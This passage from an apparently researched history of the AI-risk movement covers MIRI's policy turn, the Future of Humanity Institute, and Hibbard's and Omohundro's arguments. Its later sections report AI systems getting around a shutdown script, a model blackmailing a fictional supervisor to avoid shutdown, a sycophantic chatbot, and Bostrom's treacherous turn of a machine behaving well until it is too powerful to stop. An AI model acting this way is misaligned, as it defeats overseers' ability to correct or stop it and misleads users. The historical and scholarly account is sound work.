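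The grants also gave scientists a reason to stay involved. Researchers who already worked on verification could apply without changing subject or accepting a forecast about superintelligence, and then met people who worried about it. Some of the money therefore went to work that would have happened anyway, under another name.

### Whether governments found a proposal ready in 2023

Critics of the research-first approach can point out that governments became interested in AI risk soon after ChatGPT's release, and that the advocates had spent two decades declining to draft laws. This is a fair description of 2015, when the signatories of that January's open letter proposed no legislation. Even when the Future of Humanity Institute turned to policy, its main statement, Allan Dafoe's *AI Governance: A Research Agenda* (2018), consisted largely of questions.

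By 2023 researchers and advocates were making policy proposals. In April the Future of Life Institute published seven recommendations, including outside audits, national AI agencies and controls on access to computing power. The same month Muehlhauser, then at Open Philanthropy, posted twelve "tentative ideas" for American policy. He suggested licences for developing the most advanced models, tracking of the best chips, and a means of shutting down large clusters quickly. In July Markus Anderljung and co-authors from universities and AI companies published a plan for safety standards, registration and possibly licensing. Anderljung worked at the Centre for the Governance of AI, which had begun inside Dafoe's programme at Oxford. The earlier years of research had trained some of the people who could write these proposals.

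But the proposals were new, and hardly any had been through the cycle of hearings, objections and failed bills that Kingdon described. Muehlhauser chose the word "tentative" deliberately. Congress did not create a licensing system. In October 2023 President Joe Biden ordered companies to report on models trained with more than 10^26 operations, and on computing clusters able to perform 10^20 operations per second. His successor revoked the order in January 2025.

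The order had a computing threshold, as Hibbard's draft did, although nobody seems to have taken the idea from him. His numbers were out of date by then. A single Nvidia H100, the standard chip for training AI in 2023, performs about 10^15 operations per second at the precision engineers commonly use, enough to reach his limit for a whole machine. Few people would still want the law to prescribe human happiness as a machine's goal. The parts of his plan that lasted concerned enforcement through chips, licences and inspectors. Because these had never depended on knowing how to build a safe AI, Yudkowsky's lack of a remedy was a poor reason to leave enforcement unstudied, though it was a good reason not to legislate a design in 2003.

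Twenty years of debate might have corrected Hibbard's numbers and tested his other claims. It is impossible to know whether it would also have alienated the researchers who signed in 2015, but Yudkowsky reasonably feared that it would.

### MIRI's turn to policy

MIRI itself gave up the research-first approach. At the end of 2020 its leaders told supporters that their main line of research since 2017 had largely failed. In March 2023 Yudkowsky wrote in *Time* that the proposed six-month pause was too little. He called for an indefinite worldwide halt to large training runs, with limits on computing power that governments would enforce by bombing a rogue data centre if necessary. Bostrom had written much the same about assemblers in 2002, including the claim that a country that went ahead would endanger everyone.

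In January 2024 MIRI announced new priorities, with policy first, communication with the public second and technical research third. Its chief executive, Malo Bourgon, explained that he thought it very unlikely that researchers would learn to align a superintelligence before somebody built one, and that he expected human extinction if they did not. The public's response to the events of 2023 had also made MIRI's leaders more hopeful that governments might act. They wanted an international halt to the development of superintelligence because they believed a misaligned one would kill everyone no matter which country or company built it, so a country could not protect itself by halting alone.

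That year, according to Timelines Wiki, MIRI set up a technical governance team. The team studied how countries that distrust each other could verify an agreement, and in November 2025 it published a draft agreement. Under the draft, the United States and China would lead a coalition that banned training runs of more than 10^24 operations, well below most estimates of the compute used to train GPT-4. Members would move any cluster more powerful than sixteen H100 chips to a site that inspectors could monitor. That threshold is only about sixteen times the limit Hibbard had suggested in 2003.

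The draft reverses most of what Yudkowsky had written about relinquishment in 2001, when he expected faster chips to bring AI within reach of a lone programmer. The leading developers of the 2020s instead needed data centres costing billions of dollars, as Hibbard had predicted, and a few companies made nearly all the chips. Yudkowsky's worry remains, because better methods let people do more with fewer chips. The drafters therefore proposed to prohibit some research as well, though inspectors would find it much harder to detect than a data centre. They believed that the agreement could prevent superintelligence if governments adopted it at once, but acknowledged that the political will did not yet exist.

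## The Future of Humanity Institute and the authority of Oxford

In the 2000s, few scientists would have taken up a research programme proposed by a small charity whose main thinker had no degree. Kingdon found three qualities in successful policy entrepreneurs, one of which was a claim to a hearing. Yudkowsky had to earn that claim, which he did mainly among programmers and students, while Bostrom could draw on the authority of the University of Oxford, where he opened the Future of Humanity Institute (FHI) in 2005.

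### James Martin's gift

James Martin, a British computer consultant, had made a fortune writing and lecturing about information technology. According to Guinnessy (2005), in *Oxford tackles the future*, he had studied physics at Oxford in the 1950s and thought that university researchers had since become too specialized. In June 2005 he gave Oxford what was then the largest donation in its history. Ough (2025), in *The Anti-Catastrophe League*, puts it at more than £70 million. The Independent reported £60 million at the time, in *Computer pioneer gives Oxford £60m to solve the world's biggest problems*, and said that the university had invested the money to produce about £3 million a year.

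The gift founded the James Martin 21st Century School (now the Oxford Martin School), which funds interdisciplinary research. The newspaper mentioned climate change, ageing populations, inequality and epidemics as subjects, but not intelligent machines.

Bostrom was then a postdoctoral fellow in the philosophy faculty. He heard about Martin's plans through Julian Savulescu, another young philosopher, and made his case to the university's fundraisers. People at FHI tell a story that the university seated Bostrom and Martin together at a dinner and Bostrom won him over. Bostrom told Ough that there was no single turning point, and he can't remember which dinner was which. His share of Martin's gift was enough to pay a few people for three years.

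Anders Sandberg, a Swedish neuroscientist who had belonged to the Extropians with Bostrom, joined FHI in January 2006 and stayed until it closed. In *Future of Humanity Institute 2005-2024* (2024), an insider's history that he admits is neither complete nor unbiased, Sandberg says the most surprising thing about FHI is that it ever started. Academic funders prefer subjects with prestige, a track record and an obvious home in one discipline. FHI's subjects had none of these, but Martin could decide to fund it himself. By Sandberg's figures, the School's first grant and its extensions came to £1.3 million between 2006 and 2012, less than £200,000 a year on average.

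The School also gave FHI the recognized job of looking for long-term dangers and opportunities while other institutes in the School studied narrower topics. The School's director, Ian Goldin, expected researchers to explain how their work could change anything outside the university. If they could explain this, the School would help them reach officials.

For years FHI developed partly inside the Uehiro Centre for Practical Ethics, which Savulescu directed. The two shared offices in Littlegate House, in central Oxford. The centre's philosophers agreed that practical ethics could include global policy and the interests of future generations as well as decisions at a hospital bedside, so someone who worked on human extinction could count as an ethicist.

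### How a university post makes an idea citable

Several of Bostrom's best-known ideas were older than his institute. He had published the concepts of existential risk, astronomical waste and differential technological development by 2003, although Sandberg lists all three among the concepts that FHI invented. Oxford mainly made them easier for other people to use.

A doctoral student who uses a strange idea in a thesis has to cite a source, and the examiners will notice where it comes from. In 2002 the sources for AI risk would have included a long, unrefereed document on the Singularity Institute's website and a paper in a transhumanist journal. Once a university press has published the same argument, or an Oxford philosopher has published it in a mainstream journal, the student can cite it without vouching for it, and later authors can cite the thesis. The argument may be no better, though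 referees and editors do remove some mistakes.

*Nature* published an early example in December 2005, a short paper by Bostrom and the physicist Max Tegmark. It addressed the fear that a particle accelerator might set off a process that destroyed the Earth. Some found reassurance in the fact that natural collisions had never done so in billions of years. Bostrom and Tegmark pointed out that observers will always find that their own planet has survived, however common such disasters are. They instead used the dates at which planets form. If disasters were frequent, most observers would live on planets that formed early, but the Earth formed fairly late. From this they calculated, with 99.9 per cent confidence, that natural disasters of this kind strike a planet less than once in a billion years.

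The result did not cover man-made dangers with no natural counterpart, such as AI, but it put a calculation about the end of the world in one of the most prestigious scientific journals. Tegmark's post at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology probably helped as much as Bostrom's.

Yudkowsky could share in Oxford's authority by writing with Bostrom or for him. Ough sees their joint chapter on the ethics of AI, written for a Cambridge handbook, as a symbol of Yudkowsky's ideas entering the academic world. But those ideas had already entered it a few years earlier, in a book that Bostrom edited for Oxford University Press.

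### What FHI had to do in return

At first FHI had only three salaried researchers besides Bostrom. Faculty members from outside the institute sat on its appointment panels, and they wanted candidates whose work they could understand. FHI's first major project, which ran from 2006 to 2008 with money from the European Union, was about human enhancement. FHI and the Uehiro Centre studied the ethics of improving memory, attention and other mental abilities. Sandberg recalls that they produced what the grant required and tried to protect some time for the questions that really interested them.

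Bostrom, a transhumanist, was interested in human enhancement, and this interest led to papers that any philosophy faculty would recognize as philosophy. In 2006 the journal *Ethics* published one by Bostrom and Toby Ord, who later became a senior researcher at FHI. They proposed a test for people who think it would be bad to raise human intelligence: ask them whether it would be good to lower it. Anyone who says no is claiming that the present level is about the best possible, and should explain why. Bostrom and Ord suspected that people who gave no explanation simply preferred the way things are.

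Between November 2005 and July 2007, FHI reported 40 journal papers and 32 more in preparation, 43 articles and book chapters, 5 books, and 20 reprints and translations. Excluding the reprints, translations and unfinished papers, that is nearly one publication a week. Four people could hardly have started and finished all of that in 21 months, so the count probably includes work by unpaid associates or work begun earlier.

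Not all of FHI's research concerned what the institute thought most important. Sandberg quotes a member of the institute who explained that, without enough unrestricted money, they had to chase academic grants and do less relevant work to satisfy the funders. The member worried that private donors would see this work and decide not to give. Even in 2013, when interest in AI was growing, FHI began a collaboration with the insurer Amlin on whether insurers' reliance on the same few catastrophe models could cause many of them to fail at once. Amlin paid £900,000 over about three years.

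### *Global Catastrophic Risks*

AI was not central to FHI at the start. In the mission statement on its first website, in October 2005, FHI promised to study how new technology might "change human beings and transform the human condition", and did not mention AI. One chapter of Sandberg's report calls AI a major focus from the earliest days, but another says it "wasn't yet a core part of our academic research", although it was among the risks that worried members most. FHI's publications fit the second account better. According to its *Archived Papers*, its technical reports for 2008 were a survey on catastrophic risks, the record of a policy workshop, and a plan for whole brain emulation, or copying the working structure of a brain into software.

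In 2008, FHI held a conference in Oxford on global catastrophic risks, and Oxford University Press published a book of the same name. Yudkowsky spoke at the conference, where AI was one of several topics. The book had 22 chapters, including one by Frank Wilczek, a Nobel laureate in physics, and one on epidemics by Edwin Kilbourne, an authority on influenza vaccines. Yudkowsky wrote two, on AI and on the mental habits that distort judgement of large risks. Someone who bought the book to read about epidemics could come across his argument about AI with no sign that he was self-taught or that most AI researchers had never heard of him.

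Conference participants also filled in a questionnaire. The median respondent put the chance of human extinction by 2100 at 19 per cent, and the chance that superintelligent AI would cause it at 5 per cent, the same as for weapons made with molecular nanotechnology. Sandberg and Bostrom told readers to treat the figures sceptically. People who travel to a conference on catastrophe are likely to be more worried than most, and these respondents had no data on superintelligence. Even so, percentages in an Oxford technical report are easier to quote than an opinion on a mailing list.

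### The chapter that outgrew its book

In 2009 Bostrom began a book about existential risk. The chapter on AI kept growing, and he eventually made AI the whole subject. Meanwhile, FHI's work on human enhancement was ending. Philosophers had settled into their positions on it, and FHI's members had come to think that AI and other catastrophic risks mattered more.

The institute held its first conference devoted to AI in January 2011. Bostrom gave the participants an early manuscript of what became *Superintelligence*, and Demis Hassabis, who had just co-founded DeepMind, gave a talk. Sandberg says that FHI hired its first technical researchers on AI safety, Stuart Armstrong and Daniel Dewey, in 2011 and 2012. FHI had already published Armstrong's report *Utility indifference* in 2010. He proposed adjusting a machine's goals so that it would expect to do equally well whether or not a particular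 event occurred. A machine made indifferent to its off switch would have no reason to guard or press it.

In December 2012 Oxford hosted the annual conference of researchers trying to build general AI, followed by an FHI conference on the effects general AI might have. In September 2013 another FHI conference brought together philosophers and computer scientists. Stuart Russell gave the keynote.

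FHI had already chosen AI as a subject before the machine learning advances of the early 2010s, which Ough connects with its turn to AI. Bostrom's chapter was outgrowing its book, and the first AI conference had met, well before Hinton's network won the 2012 image contest. These dates count against the advances as the original cause, though the progress that followed made the subject look more urgent. Money from Martin also helped. Although the Oxford Martin School's *The Future of Humanity Institute* says that direct funding ended in 2012, the School spent £1.2 million over the next few years on a related programme on future technology, while Bostrom was writing.

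His colleagues discussed drafts in a study group and wrote their own papers alongside the book. One of these, *Racing to the Precipice* (2013), by Armstrong, Bostrom and Carl Shulman, shows how a worry could be turned into a model that a referee could check. In it, several teams are trying to build the first powerful AI. Each team gets a random level of capability and chooses a level of safety between 0 and 1. Precautions slow a team down, so the team with the highest capability minus safety wins. The probability of disaster is 1 minus the winner's safety.

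If one team has a capability of 0.6, its rival has 0.5, and both choose a safety level of 0.9, the stronger team wins and the chance of disaster is 10 per cent. But the weaker team can overtake it by cutting safety to just under 0.8, which raises the chance of disaster to slightly over 20 per cent. The stronger team then has a reason to cut its own precautions. In the model, extra teams and greater hostility between them could increase the danger. Less obviously, the danger also increased when teams knew more about each other's capabilities. Nobody could measure these quantities for a real project, so the model explained the danger but did not estimate its size.

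*Superintelligence* came out in 2014, also from Oxford University Press. Much of its argument rests on two claims Bostrom had published in a philosophy journal in 2012. The orthogonality thesis holds that almost any level of intelligence can go with almost any final goal, so a very intelligent machine need not be kind or wise. The instrumental convergence thesis holds that machines with very different goals would have reasons to seek some of the same things, such as their own survival and more resources. Together they support Yudkowsky's earlier point that a machine could be dangerous without being hostile.

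Bostrom then went through ways to control such a machine, either by limiting what it can do or by shaping what it wants, and found problems with all of them. Testing, for example, might fail because a machine that understood its situation would behave well until it was too powerful to stop, a change of behaviour he called the treacherous turn. Readers of Yudkowsky already knew many of these ideas, and Bostrom cited him often. Bostrom's book sorted them into named options with objections and replies, so that academic critics could dispute them point by point. It also gave everyone who joined the debate later a respectable source to cite.

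Computer scientists gave less weight to Oxford's name than philosophers or the public did. In a survey that Vincent Müller and Bostrom ran in 2012 and 2013, 29 of the 100 most-cited AI researchers replied. Sandberg admits that people working on AI doubted there was real science in AI safety, and that FHI's members began to publish at AI conferences partly in response. At one such conference in 2016, Armstrong and Laurent Orseau of DeepMind presented a paper on programs that learn by trial and error. If a person keeps interrupting such a program, it may learn to avoid the interruptions. They showed that one widely used learning method did not have this fault in the long run and that a simple change could remove it from another, results that computer scientists could check regardless of where Armstrong worked.

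### Posts, officials and larger donors

FHI grew quickly after *Superintelligence*. Between 2005 and 2016 it received a little over £4 million from the Martin School, Amlin and private donors, not counting research grants. Open Philanthropy gave it £1.6 million in 2017 and £13.3 million in 2018, the largest donation in the history of the philosophy faculty. By the end of the decade it had about 40 staff.

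FHI spent much of the new money on young people. From 2018 it offered two-year research posts, and scholarships to doctoral students across the university, including lawyers, engineers and zoologists. Contracts were short, and Sandberg estimated that only about 30 per cent of the people FHI hired got an extension. The turnover was hard on staff, but it sent a steady supply of people with Oxford on their CVs to AI companies, charities and governments. Jan Leike, who worked at FHI in 2016, later helped develop reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which people rate a model's answers and engineers use the ratings to train it. He later led alignment research at OpenAI. His time at FHI shows the kind of researcher the institute could attract by then, though such a short stay does not explain his career.

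FHI also gained better access to officials. It had held a policy workshop on catastrophic risk in 2008, but most of its contacts came later. Bostrom briefed a United Nations committee in October 2015, and eight people from FHI addressed the British parliament at various times. A parliamentary clerk who needs a witness on an unfamiliar subject can invite an Oxford academic without explaining the choice.

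People who knew the field disagree about whether the research deserved this standing. Carla Cremer, a former research scholar at FHI, told Ough that much of it was poor and perhaps harmful. She thinks the institute was wrong to treat AI, pandemics and climate change as separate risks instead of studying the institutions and incentives that produce them all. Seth Baum, who runs another research group on catastrophic risk, thinks Bostrom's picture of a single machine taking over the world is outdated. But he credits FHI with backing up its publicity with years of research, unlike Stephen Hawking and other famous people who commented on humanity's future without studying it in depth.

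### The freeze and the closure

In 2020 the philosophy faculty stopped FHI from hiring and from raising money. Much of Open Philanthropy's large grant therefore remained unspent. The institute's biggest team, which worked on AI governance, left the university in 2021 and became an independent organization. Many junior researchers left as their contracts ran out, and in late 2023 the faculty decided not to renew the remaining contracts. Oxford closed FHI on 16 April 2024.

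FHI's staff blame Oxford's bureaucracy for the institute's closure. An administrator once counted 308 emails needed to get a small grant into FHI's account after the donor and the university had both approved it. In a statement reprinted in the Oxford Times article *Oxford University close Elon Musk funded humanity institute*, Bostrom described "a pressure to conform" and "death by bureaucracy". He pointed out that the philosophy faculty was still in charge of his researchers, although most of them were by then not philosophers.

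Some of the institute's critics think Oxford wanted to distance itself from Bostrom's views. In January 2023 he published an apology for a 1996 email to the Extropians' list, in which he had written that black people were less intelligent than white people and had used a racial slur. The university suspended him while it investigated. That August it told him that it did not consider him a racist and accepted the apology as sincere. The Center for Genetics and Society's *End of the Future of Humanity* welcomed the institute's closure and suggested that Oxford was trying to end a long association with such thinking.

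The freeze came more than two years before the email became public, so the email cannot have started the trouble, though it may have influenced the final decision. Bostrom says the university told him that it lacked the capacity to manage FHI and that the email had played no part. Oxford has not contradicted him, but a university might prefer that explanation even if it was incomplete.

FHI's own conduct had also made it enemies. Ough's *Looking Back at the Future of Humanity Institute* quotes Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, a former senior member of staff, as saying that the institute "constantly incurred heavy costs for being uncooperative". The offences were mostly small. For example, staff travelled without risk assessments and once left the faculty paying the monthly bill for a guest's SIM card. Owen Cotton-Barratt, who ran the research posts, resigned in 2021 with a letter saying that Bostrom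 delegated badly and had put his own research ahead of relations with the university. Sandberg concedes in his report that FHI invested too little in those relations. This is one of the report's more credible statements because it reflects badly on the institute.

The faculty has barely explained its side. Its chairman declined to speak to Ough, and the university sent a general statement about reviewing its research structures. Two facts suggest the faculty objected to FHI itself more than to the subjects it studied. The Global Priorities Institute, which also studied the long-term future but wrote more conventional academic papers, was in the same faculty and outlasted FHI. Within four months of the closure, Oxford announced a new laboratory in the faculty for research on AI and human flourishing, with entirely different staff.

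Niel Bowerman, a former assistant director, told Ough that the philosophers valued papers in prestigious journals, while FHI valued "cool ideas that could improve the world". In its first years FHI was too poor to ignore what the philosophers valued. Open Philanthropy's money changed that, and it also left the faculty with much less reason to put up with the emails and the SIM card. Oxford could still withdraw its name, its payroll and its permission to hire, which no outside donor could replace.

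By then the ideas no longer depended on the university as they had in 2005. The governance team kept its influence after it left, and the books and papers remained in print. FHI's senior staff had considered leaving too, but were reluctant to give up the association with Oxford. Bostrom told Ough that he wished he had "pulled the plug" in 2019 or 2020.

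## People who reached similar arguments outside the two institutes

Between 1994 and 2008 several people who worked for neither the Singularity Institute nor FHI published arguments much like theirs. They included a federal judge, a Canadian philosopher and a programmer who wrote software for displaying weather data. If they worked these arguments out unaided, the ideas were available to anyone who thought hard about intelligent machines, and the founders' contribution must have been something else, perhaps persistence or fundraising. If they had read or met the founders, their work is evidence of the founders' influence.

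The sociologist Robert Merton argued in *Singletons and Multiples in Scientific Discovery* (1961) that several people usually make the same discovery once the knowledge it requires is widely shared. He thought many apparent exceptions arose because the others stopped working when they heard that someone had already made the discovery.

Wiener and Good had published the basic worry by 1965, so nobody in this period was fully independent of earlier work. Dates, citations and personal contacts can still show whether someone reached similar arguments independently of Yudkowsky and Bostrom.

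### Programs that obey too literally

Six years before the Singularity Institute opened, Weld and Etzioni (1994), two computer scientists at the University of Washington, warned in *The First Law of Robotics* that a program could do harm by following an order literally. In one of their examples, a program told to get a disk below 90 per cent full does so by deleting irreplaceable files that nobody had backed up. In another, a robot fills a pothole and leaves a steamroller and an oil slick on a busy highway.

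They worked with planners, programs that search for a sequence of actions leading to a goal, and added two kinds of rule. A "dont-disturb" rule forbids certain changes and takes priority over the user's orders. A "restore" rule requires the program to tidy up afterwards, unless this conflicts with the user's orders. Before adding an action to its plan, the program checks the action's effects against every dont-disturb rule, which takes little computing time. If the action would delete a file that is not on tape, the program can copy the file to tape first, or drop the action and look for another way.

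Weld and Etzioni assumed that the program knew everything relevant about its surroundings and was the only thing changing them. They did not consider a machine that outwits people or rewrites its own code. They also left open how much damage a program may do for a good purpose, since achieving one can require some damage.

*The First Law of Robotics* (Weld and Etzioni, 1994) took its title and its question from Asimov, before either institute existed. *Asimov's Laws of Robotics* (Clarke, 1993), a two-part article that began to appear in a professional magazine in December 1993, did the same. Most computer scientists had read Asimov's fiction, and it could lead them to the same subject independently.

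Weld and Etzioni subtitled their 1994 paper "a call to arms", but few people answered it. Pynadath and Tambe published a response, *Revisiting Asimov's First Law*, in 2001. Russell, Dewey and Tegmark quoted the 1994 paper in their list of research priorities in 2015. Although Etzioni had made the argument about careless obedience, he never accepted the larger worry about superintelligence. In 2016, when he ran a large AI research institute in Seattle, he wrote an article disputing that experts considered superintelligence a threat.

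Machine ethics developed in philosophy departments in the 2000s. In 2000 the philosopher Colin Allen and two co-authors asked how to build a machine that behaves morally and how to test it. Allen later wrote *Moral Machines* (2009) with Wendell Wallach, a scholar of bioethics at Yale. They argued that machines were starting to make decisions without supervision, so designers had to make them sensitive to moral considerations. Programmers could write an ethical theory into the machine, but the theories conflict and often require impossible calculations. The machine could instead learn morality as a child does, but then nobody could be sure what it had learned. Wallach and Allen favoured combining the two approaches.

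None of this required a machine more intelligent than people. They discussed Friendly AI in the book but treated it as speculative.

### Leslie and Posner on extinction

In *The End of the World* (1996), John Leslie, a philosopher at the University of Guelph in Ontario, surveyed the ways humanity might end. He estimated a 30 per cent risk of extinction over the next five centuries, which is the figure Joy quoted. Intelligent computers were a small part of the survey. One of his worries was that they might replace people without being conscious, which would leave nobody to enjoy the future.

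Much of the book defends the doomsday argument, which the physicist Brandon Carter had devised. Roughly 100 billion people have been born so far. Suppose the final total will be either 200 billion or 200 trillion, and you give the smaller total a 1 per cent chance. If you reason as though you were a random member of the human race, your place in the order of births is a thousand times more likely if the total is the smaller one. Bayes's rule then raises the chance of an early end from 1 per cent to about 91 per cent. Many philosophers reject the assumption of randomness. Even if the argument is sound, it does not show what will end humanity, so it gives no special reason to worry about machines.

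Leslie was independent of both institutes but influenced one of them. Bostrom wrote his doctoral thesis on reasoning of this kind and cited Leslie's book in his encyclopedia entry *Extinction, Human*, which covers AI takeover in a single sentence.

Richard Posner, an American appeals court judge and a founder of the economic study of law, came to the subject after reviewing a Margaret Atwood novel about a man-made plague. In *Catastrophe* (2004), he argued that governments should apply cost-benefit analysis to unlikely disasters. He put the loss from human extinction at $600 trillion. At that figure, a particle accelerator with a one in ten million chance per year of destroying the Earth has an expected cost of $60 million a year, which its operators could compare with the value of its discoveries. Posner included superintelligent robots among the dangers, but he gave no comparable estimate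 for them and relied on Kurzweil for the forecast.

Posner soon turned to writing about intelligence agencies and then the financial crisis. His argument survived partly because Bostrom and Ćirković included a chapter by him in *Global Catastrophic Risks*.

### Hibbard's dispute with Yudkowsky

Hibbard, who programmed weather displays, came closest to Yudkowsky's argument. He published "Super-intelligent machines" in a computer graphics newsletter in February 2001, four months before Yudkowsky released *Creating Friendly AI*. Hibbard expected machines to surpass people and to learn by reinforcement, in which a system repeats whatever earns it a reward. People's safety would therefore depend on what the machines were rewarded for. He proposed first teaching simple machines to recognize happiness in faces, voices and body language. Engineers would then build this ability into more powerful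 machines and use it to reward them when people were happy.

Yudkowsky objected that photographs of smiling people also fit other descriptions, such as "things shaped like a smile". A powerful machine could make new objects that fit such a description better than any person does. In his example, the machine fills the galaxy with tiny molecular smiley faces.

Hibbard replied that this assumed a poor version of his idea. He argued that anyone able to build a superintelligence could also build a recognizer of human expressions more accurate than a person, and that a smiley face would not fool it.

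Yudkowsky answered in *Magical Categories* that a machine's ability to tell happy people from smiley faces does not settle which it values. If the examples that gave it its goal fitted both, it might understand that its makers meant happy people and still prefer the smiley faces. More examples would help, but a superintelligence could create situations that no example had covered.

Yudkowsky was right that understanding a goal is different from having it, but neither he nor Hibbard had any evidence about whether training really produces such bizarre goals. Companies later trained chatbots by reinforcement learning from human feedback, which resembles Hibbard's plan because people's approval supplies the reward. These chatbots grasp what people mean far better than a smile detector would. But one of them showed a mild form of the fault Yudkowsky had described. In April 2025, OpenAI withdrew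 a version of ChatGPT that flattered its users excessively after a training change gave more weight to their approval.

By 2012 Hibbard had changed his design. The new machine would score its model of the world instead of the signals reaching it, so tampering with those signals would not raise its score.

### Omohundro's chess robot

Steve Omohundro had a doctorate in physics from Berkeley, had taught computer science at the University of Illinois, and had written the 3D graphics for the program Mathematica, according to Edge's *Steve Omohundro*. His company, Self-Aware Systems, was trying to build software that could improve itself. In *The Basic AI Drives*, Omohundro (2008) argued that such systems would tend to become dangerous even with harmless goals. His standard example was a robot whose only goal is to win at chess.

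1. A system with a goal chooses the actions it expects to achieve it. It makes no difference whether engineers built the system from neural networks or logical rules.
2. One available action is to change its own code. A faster algorithm would improve its chess for ever, so it has a reason to improve itself, and it would treat any barrier to doing so as a problem to solve.
3. Improvement removes wasteful preferences. Someone who prefers San Francisco to Palo Alto, Berkeley to San Francisco, and Palo Alto to Berkeley will drive in circles and burn fuel for nothing. A theorem in economics holds that an agent with no such weaknesses acts as if it were maximizing expected utility, meaning the value of each possible outcome multiplied by its probability and added up.
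4. Like Yudkowsky's Gandhi, the robot protects the goal it has, because a version of itself with another goal would win fewer games.
5. If somebody turns the robot off, it wins no more games, so it tries to stay on.
6. Nearly every goal requires space, time, matter and energy, so the robot tries to acquire more of them. In one talk Omohundro imagined a programmer discovering that his chess machine wanted to build a spaceship.

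Suppose the robot expects to win 1,000 more games if it stays on, and resisting its owner has a 60 per cent chance of success. Resisting is then worth 600 games and complying is worth none, so it resists. If its makers had also given it a dislike of resisting people that counted for more than 700 games, it would comply. Omohundro allowed for this by using the word "drives" for tendencies that would be present unless someone explicitly counteracted them, so the danger depends on how hard they are to counteract.

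The third step is weaker than the others. A machine might keep some inconsistency because removing it would use more resources than it would save, and Omohundro allowed for this exception. But a machine that does not maximize anything precisely could still infer that it cannot finish its task once it is switched off.

### Objections and replies up to 2026

One early objection was that programs have no goals in the world. *The fantasies around basic AI drives* (Responsible Intelligent Systems, 2018) pointed out that a chess program searches through positions on a board, and that nothing outside the board means anything to it. This is true of chess programs but not of recent systems that take instructions in ordinary language and then run code or send messages.

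Researchers have since tested whether such systems resist being turned off. Thorstad (2026) describes one study in *Revisiting the shutdown problem*. Jeremy Schlatter and colleagues gave thirteen leading models a series of maths problems and warned them partway through that asking for the next problem would run a script to shut them down. The three most capable, OpenAI's o3 and GPT-5 and xAI's Grok 4, got around the shutdown in 88 to 95 per cent of trials. When the researchers told the models to allow the shutdown, the rate fell to 2 per cent or less for the two OpenAI models, but only to 72 per cent for Grok 4. A team at DeepMind later found that explaining to three models exactly how to comply removed the resistance.

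Thorstad thinks these results reveal little about catastrophe, because the task was harmless and one model produced most of the problem behavior. That objection is fair, but the tests do show that a program can act to stay on without any programmer having intended it, which many of Omohundro's early critics thought impossible.

David Thorstad's main objection is philosophical. In *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (2026), he accepts that power would help an agent achieve many different goals. He argues that it does not follow that the agent will pursue power, much less that it will do so until it has permanently disempowered humanity, as the argument for catastrophe requires. Money would help Thorstad achieve most of his own goals, but he would not rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also cares about other people. A machine could also have the wrong goals without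 being dangerous, for example if it cared slightly too much about green tea. Proponents of the argument still have to show that training will produce machines that care hardly at all about what happens to people.

As evidence that it need not, Thorstad asked GPT-4o whether it would give everyone tumours to cure cancer faster, and it refused for good reasons. A chatbot's opinion about an imaginary case is weak evidence of what it would do. In his other paper, he recounts an experiment in which Claude 4 blackmailed a fictional supervisor to avoid being shut down, though it could presumably have explained why blackmail is wrong.

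He also criticizes a 2021 proof by Alexander Turner and colleagues. They showed that if one swaps the rewards among the states of a simple world, most of the resulting goals favour keeping options open, which shutdown prevents. Thorstad replaces the single shutdown state with Dreamland, a large sealed network of states where a machine can only do harmless things such as count sheep. By the same method, most machines should enter Dreamland and stay there. If the number of states doesn't matter there because a clever machine would see that they are much alike, that number is weak evidence about shutdown too. He adds that training does not produce goals at random. He values helping an old lady across the street at 1 and robbing her at −100. Swapping those numbers would make him a robber, but he did not avoid becoming one by luck.

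In *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, Tarsney (2025) answers earlier versions of these objections by Thorstad and another philosopher, Dmitri Gallow. He asks what to expect of an agent whose final goals are completely unknown. In the simplest case, one choice leads to outcome A and another lets the agent pick B or C. If every ranking of the three is equally likely, B or C ranks first two times in three, so the agent will probably take the choice with more options. Tarsney proves more general results of this kind, but also shows that we cannot rank many choices by power without knowing what the agent wants. The prediction is more useful for an agent with a good chance of gaining near-absolute power, since that would let it bring about almost any outcome it wanted.

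This means part of the argument still holds for people who really do know that little about a machine's goals. Thorstad thinks people know more than that, because they choose the training that produces the goals. Tarsney himself is unsure how hard it will be to give machines the right goals. The disagreement is now mostly about how reliably training works, which experiments can address better than proofs.

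*The Evolutionary Origin of Values* (2026) raises a different objection, that the argument assumes an agent with one overriding goal, whereas people have many goals and any truly intelligent machine would have to be equally flexible. This counts against the example of a machine whose only goal is to make paperclips, but less against Omohundro's drives, because a flexible agent with many goals still needs energy and can't achieve any of them when it is switched off.

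### How independent they were

Omohundro's argument was not an independent discovery in Merton's sense. He first presented it in *The Nature of Self-Improving Artificial Intelligence* (Omohundro, 2007), a paper for the Singularity Summit in September 2007. In the transcript of his talk (Self-Aware Systems, 2007), he takes up a quotation from Good that Yudkowsky had just used. By 1 October he was on the Singularity Institute's advisory board (Omohundro, 2007, *The Singularity Summit 2007*). He credited Carl Shulman with comments and with one exception to the drive to protect goals, which was that a machine might give itself a desire for revenge to deter enemies. Yudkowsky had already published the Gandhi argument and the Riemann hypothesis example in 2001. The derivation from economics seems to have been Omohundro's own, and it made the conclusion much more general.

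| Author | Independence from the founders | How much of their argument he or they reached |
|---|---|---|
| Weld and Etzioni | Complete | Harm from literal obedience |
| Leslie | Complete; Bostrom built on his work | Extinction as a subject for study |
| Allen and Wallach | High at first; they later discussed Friendly AI | The need to design moral behaviour |
| Hibbard | High for the 2001 column, low after that | Nearly all of it, with a different remedy |
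| Posner | Probably high, but he drew on Kurzweil | Extinction as a matter for cost-benefit analysis |
| Omohundro | Low to moderate | Why harmless goals can be dangerous |

Hibbard's column is the only strong case of someone reaching the central argument unaided. It shows that someone outside the institutes could reach the argument in 2001, so the founders cannot claim that nobody else would have thought of it. The other independent authors had parts of the argument, but nothing suggests that they were about to combine them.

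Being independent did not help an argument spread. Machine ethics did well without its own institute because its researchers had university posts, students and conferences, and Singularity Institute fellows attended some of those conferences. Hibbard made his proposal before *Creating Friendly AI* appeared and had a university job, but his proposal became best known as Yudkowsky's example of a mistake.

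Omohundro's argument spread furthest, and he had the closest ties to the institutes. Shulman wrote a paper on the basic AI drives he described for the Singularity Institute in 2010 (listed in EA Forum's *Basic AI drive*), and Bostrom developed them into his instrumental convergence thesis in 2012. That December, Omohundro gave a keynote at the Oxford conference on general AI. In *AI prediction case study 5*, researchers at FHI judged his argument better as a warning of what AIs might do than as a prediction of what they must do, which is close to Thorstad's view. In *The Basic AI Drives in One Sentence*, Omohundro (2016) recalls people at his early lectures standing up, red in the face, to scream that "economics doesn't describe intelligence".

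## Did singularitarian and transhumanist origins help or delay acceptance?

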